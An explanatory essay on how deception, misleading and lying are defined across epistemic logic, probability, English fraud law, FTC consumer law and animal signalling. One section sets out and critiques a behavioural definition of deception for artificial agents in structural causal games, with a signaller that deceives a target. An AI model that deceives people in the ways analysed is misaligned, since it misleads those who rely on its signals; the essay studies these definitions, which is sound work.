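Steffi's formula is the same as the one for intentional sincere communication. It doesn't depend on whether p is true, so it doesn't distinguish an honest mistake from an honest truth. That is reasonable in a theory of dishonesty, but it means that one can't identify mistaken misleading without also knowing whether p is true.

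The seller's formula makes the dispute over negative deception easy to state. The seller intends the buyer not to believe that the roof leaks. A worse seller might intend the buyer to believe that it *doesn't* leak, which is I(a, B(b, not p)). The second intention entails the first, but not vice versa.

In Pavel's formula, p is "Pavel is going to Pinsk". The first two parts match the definition of sincere communication, so Pavel is sincere by the standards of this logic. But he cannot be intentionally sincere, because he would then intend Trofim to believe both p and not-p, and the axioms rule out intending someone to believe a contradiction. Pavel therefore says and believes the same thing as an honest traveller, and differs only in what he wants Trofim to think.

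In this logic, a speaker who communicates a sentence also communicates everything that follows from it logically. But "Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks" doesn't logically imply that Mary hasn't seen him, so a formula for a reply like hers has to add what the speaker expects the hearer to infer. According to Cohen, Mary communicates a falsehood, whereas in the logic she communicates only a truth and hopes that John will draw a false conclusion from it. The two descriptions agree on everything that happens between Mary and John.

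These formulas all describe the speaker, and none guarantees that the hearer believes anything. Sakama and colleagues point out that sincere communication depends only on the speaker's beliefs and intentions, whereas modeling a change in the hearer's beliefs requires a logic that can represent time or the effects of actions. *On the Logic of Lying* (2012) instead models a lie as an act that changes what the hearers believe and, for simplicity, leaves out the speaker's intention. A full account of deceiving needs to include the effect on the hearer and, on the traditional definition, the speaker's intention too.

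Deception also needs a causal link between what the deceiver does and what the hearer ends up believing. *The Many Faces of Deception* (Sakama and Caminada, 2010) formalised Chisholm and Feehan's forms of deception, by commission and by omission, in a logic of action and belief. It concluded that reasoning about deception is nonmonotonic, which means that a conclusion can fail when one learns more. For example, if Pavel told Trofim he was going to Pinsk, one would normally conclude that Trofim believes it. That conclusion no longer follows if one learns that Trofim distrusts Pavel.

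Once a logic includes the hearer's later belief, it is natural to sort successful deceptions by whether the speaker said anything and whether he believed it. This gives deception by lying, by bluffing, by truthful telling and by omission. None of the four requires the speaker to have meant to deceive, but a separate category, intentional deception, does. "Deception" thus remains the general term, and intentional deception adds a condition to it, much as "deceive" adds one to "mislead" for philosophers who hold the traditional definition.

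Two further categories concern who deceives whom. In indirect deception, false information passes from person to person. Suppose that Andrew lies to Ben, who believes him and repeats the claim to Gertrude. Gertrude now has a false belief that began with a lie, but nobody lied to her. Ben's statement to her meets the definition of intentional sincere communication, and Andrew didn't address her and may not know that she exists.

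In self-deception the same person plays both roles, but simply substituting a for b doesn't work. Suppose Beth believes that she was not her father's favourite and deceives herself into believing that she was. If she holds both beliefs at once, she believes a contradiction, which the axioms forbid. Her intention is a problem too. Sakama and colleagues call a person rationally balanced about a sentence if, when she believes it, she doesn't intend to stop believing it. In their logic, anyone who intends to believe p also intends not to believe not-p. So if Beth believes not-p and intends to believe p, she is not rationally balanced about not-p. Adding times removes the contradiction, since Beth can believe one thing in March and the other by June. But she is still not rationally balanced in March, which may be why so many accounts of self-deception do without intention.

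### From yes-or-no belief to degrees

In these logics, Trofim either believes that Pavel is going to Minsk or doesn't. But people are often unsure, and a remark can raise their confidence in a falsehood from 20% to 60%. *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* therefore defines misleading as causing a false belief or a less accurate credence (degree of confidence).

Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, counts a message as deceptive if the sender could have sent another one that would have left the receiver's beliefs closer to the truth. He uses this comparative definition because "false belief" has no obvious translation into probabilities. If a person's beliefs count as inaccurate whenever she gives the truth a probability below 1, nearly everyone has inaccurate beliefs nearly all the time, and too much counts as deception. If her beliefs count as inaccurate only when she gives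 the truth a probability of zero, almost nothing counts as deception.

"Closer" has an exact meaning. Let m be the message sent and n some other message the sender could have sent, and suppose that n would have left the receiver giving the true state at least some probability. Then m is deceptive if, for some number k that is at least 0 and less than 1,

beliefs after m = k × (beliefs after n) + (1 − k) × (beliefs that give the truth no probability).

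In other words, one can get from n's beliefs to m's by mixing in a belief that gives the true state zero probability. Sobel proves that this holds exactly when m and n lead to different beliefs and no state's probability falls by a larger factor than the true state's in moving from n's beliefs to m's. He also defines a stricter notion, calling a message strongly deceptive if one can get from m's beliefs to n's by mixing in certainty of the truth. The two definitions coincide when there are only two possible states, but strong deception is rare when there are more.

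Under this definition, if every seller exaggerates and every buyer discounts the exaggeration correctly, the sellers lie but don't deceive. A sender can also deceive without lying, by making a true statement or staying silent when something more informative was available. Nothing the sender says can be deceptive if the receiver's beliefs would be the same whatever the sender said. A perfectly rational receiver can still be deceived, because correct reasoning from a signal can still lead to a wrong answer.

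Comparing a message with another that could have been sent also turns the dispute over ignorance and error into one about which beliefs to use as the baseline. Suppose that the reader of the censored newspaper gave a 1% chance to an earthquake that week, and that the report would have raised it to 99%. Hiding the page leaves her beliefs no less accurate than they were before, but much less accurate than they would have been if she had read the report. Someone who uses her earlier beliefs as the baseline will deny that she was misled, as critics of negative deception do. On Sobel's baseline, which is what she would have believed, hiding the page is deceptive if showing it was possible.

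Sobel gives two reasons for rejecting the receiver's earlier beliefs, or prior, as the baseline. With that baseline, a sender could count as deceptive even when her choice of message had no influence on the receiver. A sender might also be unable to avoid deceiving, as Pavel would be if Trofim were so suspicious that anything Pavel did, including saying nothing, moved him away from the truth. These are good reasons if deceiving is something a person can be blamed for. They matter less to whether Trofim is worse informed than he was before.

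Sobel's own baseline also has a drawback. Under it, a partial answer can be deceptive even if it improves the hearer's beliefs, because the speaker could have given a full answer. A doctor who tells a patient the diagnosis but leaves out the likely course of the illness may have deceived him by this standard, though the patient knows more than he did before. Sobel suspects that the weaker of his two definitions permits "too much" deception.

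### An object to the north

Even with the baseline fixed, accuracy can be hard to measure. Zack Davis's post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* tries out a definition on which a signal is deceptive if it makes the receiver less accurate and benefits the sender. He measures accuracy as the logarithm of the probability that the receiver gives to the true state. A commenter objected with the following example.

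A seeker is looking for an object that is equally likely to lie north, south, east or west. She meets a witness who knows where it is. Two thirds of witnesses are honest, and the rest are hostile and point in the opposite direction. The seeker knows these proportions. The object is to the north, and a hostile witness says "south".

The seeker correctly reasons that the object is south if the witness is honest and north if he is hostile. That rules out east and west, so she now gives south a probability of 2/3 and north 1/3. She walks south, directly away from the object. But the probability she gives to north, the true direction, has risen from 1/4 to 1/3, so by the logarithmic measure the hostile witness has made her more accurate.

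A different scoring rule, squared error, gives the opposite answer. It takes the gap between each state's probability and its correct value (1 for the true state, 0 for the others), squares the gaps and adds them up, so a lower score is better. Before the seeker asks, the gaps are 3/4 for north and 1/4 for each of the other three, and the score is 9/16 + 3/16 = 0.75. After "south", the gaps for north and south are both 2/3, and the score is 4/9 + 4/9, or about 0.89. By this measure, she has become less accurate. The rules differ because the logarithmic score depends only on the probability of the true state, while squared error is also higher when the remaining probability is concentrated on one false state.

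| Seeker's beliefs | North (true) | South | East | West | Logarithmic score (higher is better) | Squared error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before asking | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | −1.39 | 0.75 |
| After "south" | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | −1.10 | 0.89 |
| After "north" | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | −0.41 | 0.22 |

A slight change in the numbers undermines the case for squared error as the right measure. If a share h of witnesses are honest, the squared error after "south" is 2h², which is worse than 0.75 only when h is above about 0.61. The logarithmic score gets worse only when h is above 0.75. Between those values, which include two thirds, squared error gets worse while the logarithmic score improves. With 55% honest witnesses, the seeker becomes more accurate by both rules, yet she still thinks south is the likeliest direction. Both scores improve because she has learned to rule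 out east and west.

Sobel's definition avoids the problem by instead comparing the seeker's beliefs after "south" with those she would have held if the witness had said "north", when she would have given north 2/3 and south 1/3. Her beliefs after "south" are an equal mix of those beliefs and certainty that the object is south. So "south" is deceptive, and in this example it is also strongly deceptive. When the comparison is with "north", both scoring rules agree as long as more than half of witnesses are honest.

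Neither rule measures how badly the seeker's search goes. Suppose an unusual witness says "east". The seeker, who has never heard of such witnesses, gives north zero probability, and her squared error rises to about 1.56. By both rules this is much worse than "south". But she walks east, at right angles to the object, which in the example is better than walking directly away from it. The scores treat all wrong answers alike, whether they are off by 90 degrees or 180. Sobel notes that a definition of deception could take distance into account where some states are nearer to the truth than others.

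The hostile witness also makes the seeker more accurate on some questions and less accurate on others. Her probability that the object is south, which is false, rises from 1/4 to 2/3. Her probability that it is north, which is true, rises slightly. Her probability that it lies along the north–south line, which is also true, rises from 1/2 to 1. Another reader's comment on *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* shows the same effect with people. Suppose that 98% of people tell the truth, half of them good and half of them evil, and that the remaining 2% are evil and lie. One of the liars tells you that he is good. Your probability that he is an evil liar rises from 2% to about 4%, but your probability that he is evil falls from 51% to about 4%. Whether you have become more accurate depends on whether you distinguish the two sorts of evil people.

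So we can't say whether the seeker was misled until we specify what she might have been misled about, what to compare her beliefs with, and how errors count. These choices hardly matter in Trofim's case, because he goes confidently wrong about the one thing at issue. They matter more for silence, half-answers and sources that people already partly distrust. This is only a modest argument for splitting "misled" into several concepts, because "far" also needs a starting point and a way of measuring, and nobody takes that to show that there are several kinds of distance.

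## Intention, knowledge and carelessness

Two speakers can cause the same false belief but differ in what they wanted, what they knew and how careful they were. Pavel wanted Trofim to be wrong about his destination, while Steffi thought she was telling Paul the truth about Friday. Philosophers disagree about whether Steffi deceived Paul. Courts face a similar question whenever an honest mistake costs somebody money, and they have found they need more than two answers.

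### The dispute over unintended deceiving

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers disagree about whether deception must be intentional. Raphael Demos, Gary Fuller, Chisholm and Feehan, Jonathan Adler and Bernard Gert think that a person can deceive someone inadvertently or by mistake. Leonard Linsky, Annette Barnes, Thomas Carson, Jennifer Saul and Paul Faulkner think that deceiving is always intentional. Carson uses "mislead" for causing a false belief, intentionally or not.

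One argument for counting Steffi as a deceiver is that Paul is deceived about Friday and she brought this about, so she must have deceived him. But "deceived" can mean "mistaken", as in Mele's remark about his keys, and people can be mistaken without anyone having deceived them. Similarly, if Paul were lost because Steffi had given him bad directions, it wouldn't follow that she had lost him. The argument works only if deceiving someone is just causing them to have a false belief, which is the point in dispute.

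Grammar doesn't settle much either. "Deceive" is a success verb, but success verbs don't always imply intention, since people win raffles without trying and find coins they weren't looking for. "She intentionally deceived him" doesn't sound redundant, but this is only weak evidence that deception can be unintentional. "She deliberately lied" doesn't sound redundant either, and lying requires an intention on the most widely accepted definition.

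Those who think deception requires intention can point to how people answer accusations. Someone who breaks a vase and says "I didn't mean to" admits breaking it and asks to be excused. If Paul says "You deceived me about Friday" and Steffi replies "But I thought it was true," she seems to be denying that she deceived him. "Deceive" is more like "cheat" than "break" in this way. But she may be rejecting only what "deceived" suggests rather than what it means, as people sometimes do when they use "not", so this argument favours the intention condition only slightly.

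A better argument for requiring intention is that it excludes the accidents and honest errors that the dictionary definition lets in, but other conditions could exclude them too. *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* proposes that behaviour is deceptive if and only if its function is to mislead. A false belief produced by such behaviour is no accident, even if nobody intended it. Steffi's remarks don't have this function, so a philosopher can deny that she deceived Paul without requiring intention. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, lists a forthcoming defence of the functional view by the same author, who calls it the best analysis currently available.

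Much of the dispute disappears if both sides stop using the word "deceive", as Chalmers recommends. They agree that Steffi caused Paul's false belief without intending it to be false. Gert would call this deceiving by mistake and Carson would call it misleading by mistake, but both descriptions fit the same facts. The two terms aren't exactly equivalent, since Chisholm and Feehan count hiding a newspaper as deception and Carson's "mislead" requires a false belief, but that difference doesn't concern intention.

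Part of the dispute is about what speakers owe their hearers, and it would remain however we defined "deception". Suppose Paul books a hotel for Saturday because Steffi told him Friday was free, then finds he has missed the talk he came for. Two people who agree on all the facts may still disagree about whether she owes him an apology, or the price of the room. One thinks speakers owe their hearers only sincerity, and the other thinks they also owe them some effort to be right. Asking whether she intended to mislead him wouldn't settle this, because she plainly didn't, so they would want to know whether she had checked the calendar.

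### Between aiming and accident

A speaker can be related to a bad result of what she says in at least five ways:

- she aims at it, as an end or as a means to something else;
- she doesn't want it but knows that it will happen;
- she sees that it may happen and doesn't care;
- she doesn't see that it may happen, but would have if she had taken reasonable care;
- she took reasonable care and was unlucky.

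"Intentional" covers the first of these and leaves out the last two. Whether it covers the second is a long-standing problem in ethics and law. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) offers a test that excludes the second. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to produce that outcome too. In the paper's example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He wouldn't start the fire if he were sure of getting the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. He would still start the fire if Alice's car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy the car. Lawyers call Bob's attitude to the money direct intent and his attitude to the car indirect intent.

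The same thing happens with beliefs. In the film *Yes Man*, Carl has to answer "yes" to everything. Alison, who doesn't know this, asks him to move in with her. He says yes because of the rule, knowing that she will wrongly think he wants to. He would still say yes if she were going to believe this whatever he said. By the test, he doesn't intend her false belief, although he is as sure as any liar that he will cause it. Krstić (2023) holds that people in such cases do intend to deceive, and calls their intention oblique. He argues that many lies philosophers describe as told without an intention to deceive do involve one, sometimes an oblique one. The traditional definition includes the word "intentionally" but doesn't settle which view is right.

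Wanting a result and causing it are also not enough for intending it. Ward and colleagues discuss an old example in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis did not kill him intentionally. Similarly, Pavel might plan to trick Trofim but first drop an old ticket to Minsk by accident. If Trofim sees it and forms the false belief Pavel wanted him to have, Pavel has not deceived him on purpose.

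When a speaker deceives a hearer, the hearer comes to believe something and the belief is false. The speaker can aim at the first result while merely knowing about the second. A seller who says that his leaking roof is sound wants the buyer to believe it, but he doesn't want the belief to be false, and he would be glad to learn that someone had mended the roof. Pavel is less usual, because he does want Trofim to be wrong.

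Barnes describes a case that falls between those of the seller and Michael. A shy rabbit lives in Evelyn's garden. Alyce wants to make sure Evelyn believes she is seeing a rabbit there, whether or not it is real, so she puts a fake one in the garden. Evelyn calls to say she is looking at a rabbit, but she is looking at the fake. Alyce seems to have deceived her. Yet Alyce can't tell which rabbit Evelyn is looking at, so she neither knows nor believes that Evelyn's belief is false, though she knows it may be false because of what she did.

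| Case | Speaker's relation to the hearer's belief | Speaker's relation to its being false |
|---|---|---|
| Pavel and Trofim | Aims at it | Aims at it |
| The seller and the leaking roof | Aims at it | Knows it |
| Carl and Alison | Knows it will result | Knows it |
| Alyce and the fake rabbit | Aims at it | Knows it may be false, and made it so |
| Michael and the bridge | Aims at it | Disregards the risk |
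| Steffi mistaken about Friday | Aims at it | Careless or blameless |
| Steffi and the two Lewises | Careless or blameless | Would know, if she knew what Paul thought |

Steffi's two entries are uncertain because the stories leave out facts we need. She was careless about Friday if she read last year's calendar, but blameless if the department printed the wrong date. In the other story, it matters whether Paul is known for loving Narnia, because anyone announcing a talk on "Lewis" to such a person should probably say which Lewis.

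These differences affect what each person would do if the circumstances were different. If Trofim hadn't fallen for the trick, Pavel would have tried something else, whereas Carl wouldn't have cared. We can't tell from the story whether Michael would stop saying the bridge was safe if he knew it was dangerous.

### Reading belief and intention from behaviour

All these distinctions depend on what is in the speaker's mind, which is a problem when people disagree about whether the speaker has one. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023) wanted a definition that applies to artificial agents, so in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* they adapted Carson's, which covers Michael's case. They replaced its references to belief and intention with tests of what an agent does and what it would have done in other circumstances.

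A structural causal game is a diagram of what influences what, together with the relevant probabilities and payoffs. It has chance variables for the state of the world, decision variables for what each agent does, and utility variables for what each agent gets. Solid arrows show which variables affect which others, and dotted arrows show what an agent can observe before deciding. Each agent chooses the policy with the highest expected payoff, where a policy specifies an action for everything the agent might observe.

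The main example has a signaller and a target. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only the signaller knows which. The signaller either retreats or defends, and the target sees this before deciding whether to attack. The target gets 1 point for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone, and nothing otherwise. The signaller gets 2 points if the target doesn't attack, plus 1 for doing what suits its type, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak.

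Suppose the signaller always defends, and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. Neither can do better by changing its policy alone. A strong signaller already gets the maximum of 3. A weak one gets 2 by defending and would get only 1 by retreating, because the target would attack. Both types defend, so the target learns nothing from seeing a defence, and it does best to assume that the signaller is strong and leave it alone.

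The definition then works as follows.

An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it knew the proposition was true, and would have acted differently had it known the proposition was false. The target never attacks. It would do the same if it knew the signaller was strong, but would attack if it knew the signaller was weak. So the target believes that the signaller is strong, and this belief is false when the signaller is weak.

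*Intention.* An agent intends to influence something if that was its reason for acting, so that it would have acted differently if the effect had already been achieved. If the target were never going to attack, the signaller would do better with the honest policy of defending when strong and retreating when weak, which would earn 3 points every time. Always defending would earn an average of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9. So the signaller defends in order to prevent an attack.

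*Deception.* The signaller deceives the target about a proposition if three conditions hold:

1. the signaller intends to bring about the target's decision;
2. the target believes the proposition, and it is false;
3. the signaller does not believe the proposition.

The first two conditions hold when the signaller is weak, as just shown. The third holds because the signaller defends whatever its type, so it would still have defended if it had known that the proposition was false. By this definition, a weak signaller that defends has deceived the target about its strength.

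Ward and colleagues also give two cases that the definition is meant to exclude. In the first, a case of inadvertent misleading, one submarine honestly reports the position of a minefield to another, but noise garbles the message and the second submarine gets the position wrong. The first submarine wanted the second to avoid the mines, so it did not intend the decision the second actually made. In the other, a case of mistaken misleading, a tennis umpire whose view of the ball is 99% accurate calls a ball in when it was out. The third condition excludes this case because the umpire believes the call.

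The definition depends heavily on the account of intention, which the 2023 paper adapts from Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner. A year later, *The Reasons that Agents Act* identified problems with their account, including that it allows agents to intend outcomes they don't believe they can influence. The paper also had to revise its own first test, the one applied to Bob and the garage. Suppose Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and would keep her money if giving brought only one of these benefits. If any one benefit were guaranteed whether or not she gave, she might still give for the other two, so the first test could miss all three. Ward and colleagues therefore look for a set of outcomes that, if guaranteed together, would make another action just as good, and require that no smaller set would do. The newsletter Alice gets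 from the charity isn't in the set because removing it makes no difference.

A last refinement deals with luck. A spy signals to enemy submarines to lure them into a minefield, but sometimes the signal doesn't arrive and a submarine picks a direction at random. If that submarine heads into the minefield, the spy didn't intentionally send it there, because it would have gone there whatever the spy did. The final version therefore defines intention relative to the circumstances in which the agent's action makes the difference.

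### Where the behavioural definition goes wrong

The war game is a strange example of causing a false belief, because the weak signaller only keeps the target from losing one it already has. The target starts out 90% sure that the signaller is strong and, because both types defend, is still 90% sure afterwards. It would have made the same decision if it had seen nothing. Chisholm and Feehan would count this as deception, and so would Sobel, because a retreat would have left the target closer to the truth. But the second condition, as stated, requires only that the target has a false belief, not that the signaller contributed to it.

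The behavioural test for belief is also fairly easy to pass. With these payoffs, the target leaves the signaller alone whenever it thinks that strength is more likely than weakness, so it would count as believing that the signaller is strong even if it were only 51% confident. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that treating belief as all-or-nothing may measure deception less precisely than a continuous scale would. They also accept that behaviour may not reveal what an agent believes or intends.

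The same test is too demanding for the signaller. A strong signaller observes that it is strong, but it would have defended either way, so by the definition it doesn't believe it is strong. This does no harm in the war game. But suppose a seller sincerely thinks his roof is sound, and would have said so even if he had known it leaked. What he says doesn't depend on what he knows, so by the definition he doesn't believe the roof is sound. If the roof does leak and the buyer trusts him, he counts as a deceiver, whereas on the traditional definition he is simply mistaken. Someone might prefer to call him a deceiver, since the buyer could never have relied on his word, but that judges him by what he was ready to do rather than what he did.

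The first condition causes a more serious problem, because it concerns the hearer's *decision* and not his belief. Suppose that Steffi tells Paul about the talk on "Lewis and the Christians" because she wants him to come. Paul loves C. S. Lewis and has no interest in David Lewis. He comes because he falsely believes that the talk is about C. S. Lewis, and he would have stayed at home if he had known it wasn't. Steffi intended his decision and doesn't believe that the talk is about C. S. Lewis. All three conditions hold, so she counts as having deceived him, although this is a standard example of the inadvertent misleading that the definition is supposed to exclude.

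The submarine case avoids this problem only because the misunderstanding leads to a decision that the sender didn't want. Ward and colleagues explain that the sender isn't deceiving because it does not intend the *false belief*, but by that reasoning Steffi isn't deceiving either. The obvious repair is to make intending the false belief part of the first condition. This would complicate the definition, because belief in these games is inferred from decisions and isn't itself a variable that an agent can aim at. To intend a belief, an agent would have to act differently depending on what the other agent would have done with better information.

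### Fraud, negligence and innocence in English law

English courts have long had to decide where honest error ends and fraud begins, and the leading case is the House of Lords' *Derry v Peek* (1889). In February 1883 the directors of a tramway company in Plymouth issued a prospectus stating that its Act of Parliament gave the company the right to use steam power instead of horses. But the Act allowed steam only with the consent of the Board of Trade, a government department. Sir Henry Peek bought shares. The Board refused consent except for parts of the line, the company failed, and Peek sued the directors for deceit.

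The trial judge found that the directors had honestly believed what they wrote, and dismissed the claim. The Court of Appeal held them liable because they had no reasonable grounds for their belief. The House of Lords, then the highest court, restored the trial judge's decision. Lord Halsbury thought the statement was untrue and likely to mislead people who might buy shares, but agreed that this did not make it deceit.

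Lord Herschell, who gave the main judgment, held that a claim for deceit needs proof of fraud. A claimant proves fraud by showing that someone made a false statement knowingly, without believing it, or recklessly, "careless whether it be true or false". He thought the third was an example of the second, since someone who doesn't care whether a statement is true can have no real belief in it. A false statement is therefore not fraudulent if the person making it honestly believes it, even if the belief is foolish. Motive is irrelevant, so a person can commit fraud without wanting to cheat or injure anyone.

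The word "careless" had caused much of the trouble. The directors' barrister, Sir Horace Davey, distinguished carelessness that *leads to* an untrue statement, such as copying the wrong date from a calendar, from carelessness about *whether* the statement is untrue, such as Michael's. One of the lower-court judges had treated the two as the same, reading "recklessly" as "without reasonable grounds".

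Herschell's reasoning also explains why Michael's bluff is so close to a lie. When someone makes a statement for another person to act on, the hearer will assume that the speaker at least believes it, so the speaker vouches for his own belief as well as for the fact. Michael knows he has no view about whether the bridge is safe, so he knowingly misrepresents what he believes.

Claiming an unreasonable belief protects a speaker only up to a point, for two reasons. The weaker the grounds for an alleged belief, the harder it is for a court to accept that the speaker held it, so a lack of grounds can be evidence of fraud, though it is not itself fraud. And someone who shuts his eyes to the facts, or deliberately avoids asking about them, has no honest belief in Herschell's sense and counts as a fraud just as if he had known them. The list of five doesn't handle this case well, because such a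 person takes steps not to find out, which looks more like planning than indifference.

*Derry v Peek* is still the law, and LawTeacher's student summary of the case, updated in March 2026, describes it as the foundation of the English law of deceit. Maitland Chambers' *FoodCo UK LLP v Henry Boot Developments Ltd* (2010) summarises a later decision that followed it and added that a prediction was fraudulent only if the speaker understood it to imply something false. It was not enough that a reasonable hearer would have understood it that way. This would clear Steffi of fraud in the Lewis case, since she never realised that her words had the other meaning.

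Herschell reached his conclusion "with some reluctance". He thought that people who invite the public to invest ought to check what they say, and that perhaps the law should require it, but that this was a job for Parliament. He objected to imposing such a duty by calling careless people fraudulent. Lord Bramwell, who also insisted on proof of actual fraud, made a similar complaint about the expression "legal fraud". He said lawyers used it only when they couldn't prove the actual kind.

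Parliament eventually supplied a rule for contracts in the Misrepresentation Act 1967. Suppose a seller tells a buyer that the roof was replaced last year, and it wasn't. What follows depends on the seller's state of mind:

| What the seller thought | Type of misrepresentation | What the buyer can claim |
|---|---|---|
| He knew that it was false | Fraudulent | Cancel the contract, damages, or both |
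| He had no idea and didn't care | Fraudulent | The same |
| He believed it without reasonable grounds | Negligent | Damages; the buyer may also be able to cancel |
| He believed it on reasonable grounds | Innocent | Cancel the contract, or damages instead if the court prefers |

The buyer can sometimes lose the right to cancel, even in a case of fraud. Estates Gazette's *Damages in lieu of rescission* explains that where there was no negligence, the buyer can get damages only if the court chooses to award them in place of cancellation, and that the court seems unable to do so if the buyer has already lost the right to cancel.

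The consequences don't get steadily milder down the table. Under section 2(1) of the Act, a seller who was not fraudulent is liable for damages as if he had been, unless he proves that he believed what he said on reasonable grounds. Which?'s *Misrepresentation Act 1967*, a consumer guide, points out that this reverses the usual burden, so the buyer doesn't have to prove negligence. The amount is also the same as for fraud. According to a note on the section published by PacLII, a database of Pacific law, the courts award enough to put the buyer where he would have been had he never made the contract.

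English law therefore distinguishes fraud from carelessness in name, as Herschell wanted, but often awards the same damages for both. The main difference is who has to prove what. A seller who had reasonable grounds but no record of them may have to pay as a careless seller would, because the court can't tell them apart. The Act also applies only between parties to a contract. Peek bought his shares from the company, so section 2(1) would not have given him a claim against its directors, nor would it give Paul a claim against Steffi.

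### Deceptive practices without a deceiver

Consumer law often disregards the speaker's state of mind. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement and later restated it (FTC 2016). Under this test, something a business says, leaves out or does is deceptive if it would probably mislead a reasonable consumer in that situation and is also material, meaning that it would probably affect what consumers do. If a practice is aimed mainly at a particular group, the Commission considers what would be reasonable for members of that group. A guide to advertising law from the American advertisers' association (ANA 2025) still gives this as the law, and adds that the Commission need not prove that anyone was injured.

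This test does not require that the advertiser intend to deceive or that anyone form a false belief, so an advertisement can be deceptive before anyone has seen it. "Deceptive" here describes what a practice is likely to do to reasonable people, while "deceive", on the traditional definition, describes something that one person has done to another. The difference makes sense because the Commission's role includes asking courts to stop practices, and a misleading advertisement is worth stopping even if the advertiser sincerely believes it.

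*On the Relation Between Damage and Deception* (Sobel, 2023) gives some examples. Kellogg's claimed that children who ate its Frosted Mini-Wheats were 20% more attentive than children who skipped breakfast, and cited a study. The Commission argued that the claim was misleading although not literally false, because half the children in the study had shown no improvement. Machinima, a video company, paid people to include Xbox footage in their reviews and asked them not to mention the payments. The problem was that viewers would think the reviews were independent, although there was no evidence that they were false.

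The requirement that a claim be material connects what consumers believe with what they choose. Sobel shows that this connection can be exact. Suppose a shopper only has to decide whether to buy a product, and she would be better off without it. Of two messages the company might send, the more damaging one for shoppers in this position as a class is the one that makes the product seem more likely to be worth buying, regardless of what else it gets wrong. Choosing among several products, or deciding how much to buy, requires a different comparison. This fits Sobel's general conclusion that the right definition of deception depends on the decision at stake. However, he treats harm as a consequence of deception, not as part of its definition.

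Australia's main rule, section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law, is simpler. It forbids conduct in trade or commerce that is misleading or deceptive, or likely to mislead or deceive. A business can break it even when acting honestly.

The dictionary's definition of deception covers everything the traditional one does and more, but the FTC's test only partly overlaps with the traditional definition. If Steffi ran a company that sold tickets for talks, an honest mistake about Friday could count as a deceptive practice. Pavel's remark might not count, even if it were an advertisement, because most hearers would take him at his word. It may fall outside Cohen's definition for the same reason. A test based on what ordinary consumers would think will always miss some tricks that work only on one person.

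## Deception without intentions: animal signals and signalling games

The FTC can find an advertisement deceptive without showing what the advertiser intended. Biologists need to identify deception in a similar way, because many of the animals they study probably intend nothing. Female *Photuris* fireflies answer courting males of another genus, *Photinus*, with the flashes of *Photinus* females, and then eat the males that come. The fork-tailed drongo, an African bird, gives alarm calls when no predator is near and takes the food that meerkats leave behind as they flee. *Deception: a functional account* (Artiga and Paternotte, 2018) describes male scorpion flies that imitate females to collect the insects that courting males hand over, and later offer these insects to real females.

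Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, think the traditional definition is too narrow because it requires intention, which excludes fireflies that have evolved to mislead. A definition without that requirement needs another way to exclude accidents, such as a bird's sneeze that happens to sound like an alarm call. Most researchers on animal deception require that the sender benefit. If drongos that give false alarms eat better and leave more offspring, natural selection will preserve the false alarms, so it is no accident that meerkats run from them. Misleading that persists because of what it achieves is called functional deception, and it requires no intention.

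It is less clear that one account should cover both Pavel and a firefly. Artiga and Paternotte argue that it should, partly because it can be hard to tell whether a monkey's false alarm is intentional. When a subordinate capuchin gives a predator alarm and then takes the food that dominant monkeys have abandoned, a biologist will want to record the episode without first settling what capuchins can think. That is a good reason to have a general term, but not to give up a narrower one for animals that clearly have intentions.

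*Altruistic Deception* (Birch 2019) treats biological deception as a technical term, like "altruism" in biology. Captain Oates was altruistic in the ordinary sense because he sacrificed himself out of concern for his companions. Diseased ants that leave the colony to die alone are altruistic only in the technical sense, in which an act lowers the actor's own survival or reproduction, raises another's, and persists because of that benefit. Birch therefore cares little whether a definition of deception matches ordinary intuitions, as long as it covers the cases biologists regard as central and helps them find new ones.

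### How signals acquire meaning

Most of this work uses the sender-receiver game, a model that the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969. A sender observes a state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver, who sees only the signal, chooses an act. The state and the act together determine what each player gets. Lewis assumed that both players choose rationally. Brian Skyrms later showed that natural selection or simple trial-and-error learning can replace rational choice, so the model applies even to bacteria.

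Suppose one monkey can see whether an eagle or a leopard is coming and can make either of two sounds. A second monkey can't see the predator, but it can hide in the bushes, which is safe from eagles, or climb a tree, which is safe from leopards. Both monkeys benefit if the second one chooses the safe place. At first neither sound means anything. But if the first monkey happens to make sound 1 slightly more often for eagles, the second does slightly better by hiding when it hears sound 1, and the first then benefits from using sound 1 for eagles more consistently. They can end up with a reliable code, though the opposite code would have worked just as well. Either code is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither monkey can do better by changing only its own behaviour.

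The monkeys' sounds can come to signal predators because the monkeys have a common interest. If the sender gained whenever the receiver chose wrongly, it would do best to break any connection between sounds and predators that the receiver could use. As Davis explains in *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, the sender would then have no code to lie with, because none would develop. Deception can last only if the signal is reliable enough, from other senders or on other occasions, that receivers still benefit from responding to it.

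Skyrms measures the information that a signal M carries about a state S by how much it changes the probability of S:

information about S in M = log₂ [ P(S given M) / P(S) ]

A signal carries 1 bit in favour of a state if it raises the state's probability from 1/4 to 1/2, and −1 bit if it lowers the probability from 1/2 to 1/4. P(S given M) is how often S is the case when senders send M, so these probabilities needn't be anyone's beliefs. Receivers without minds can still evolve responses that suit them.

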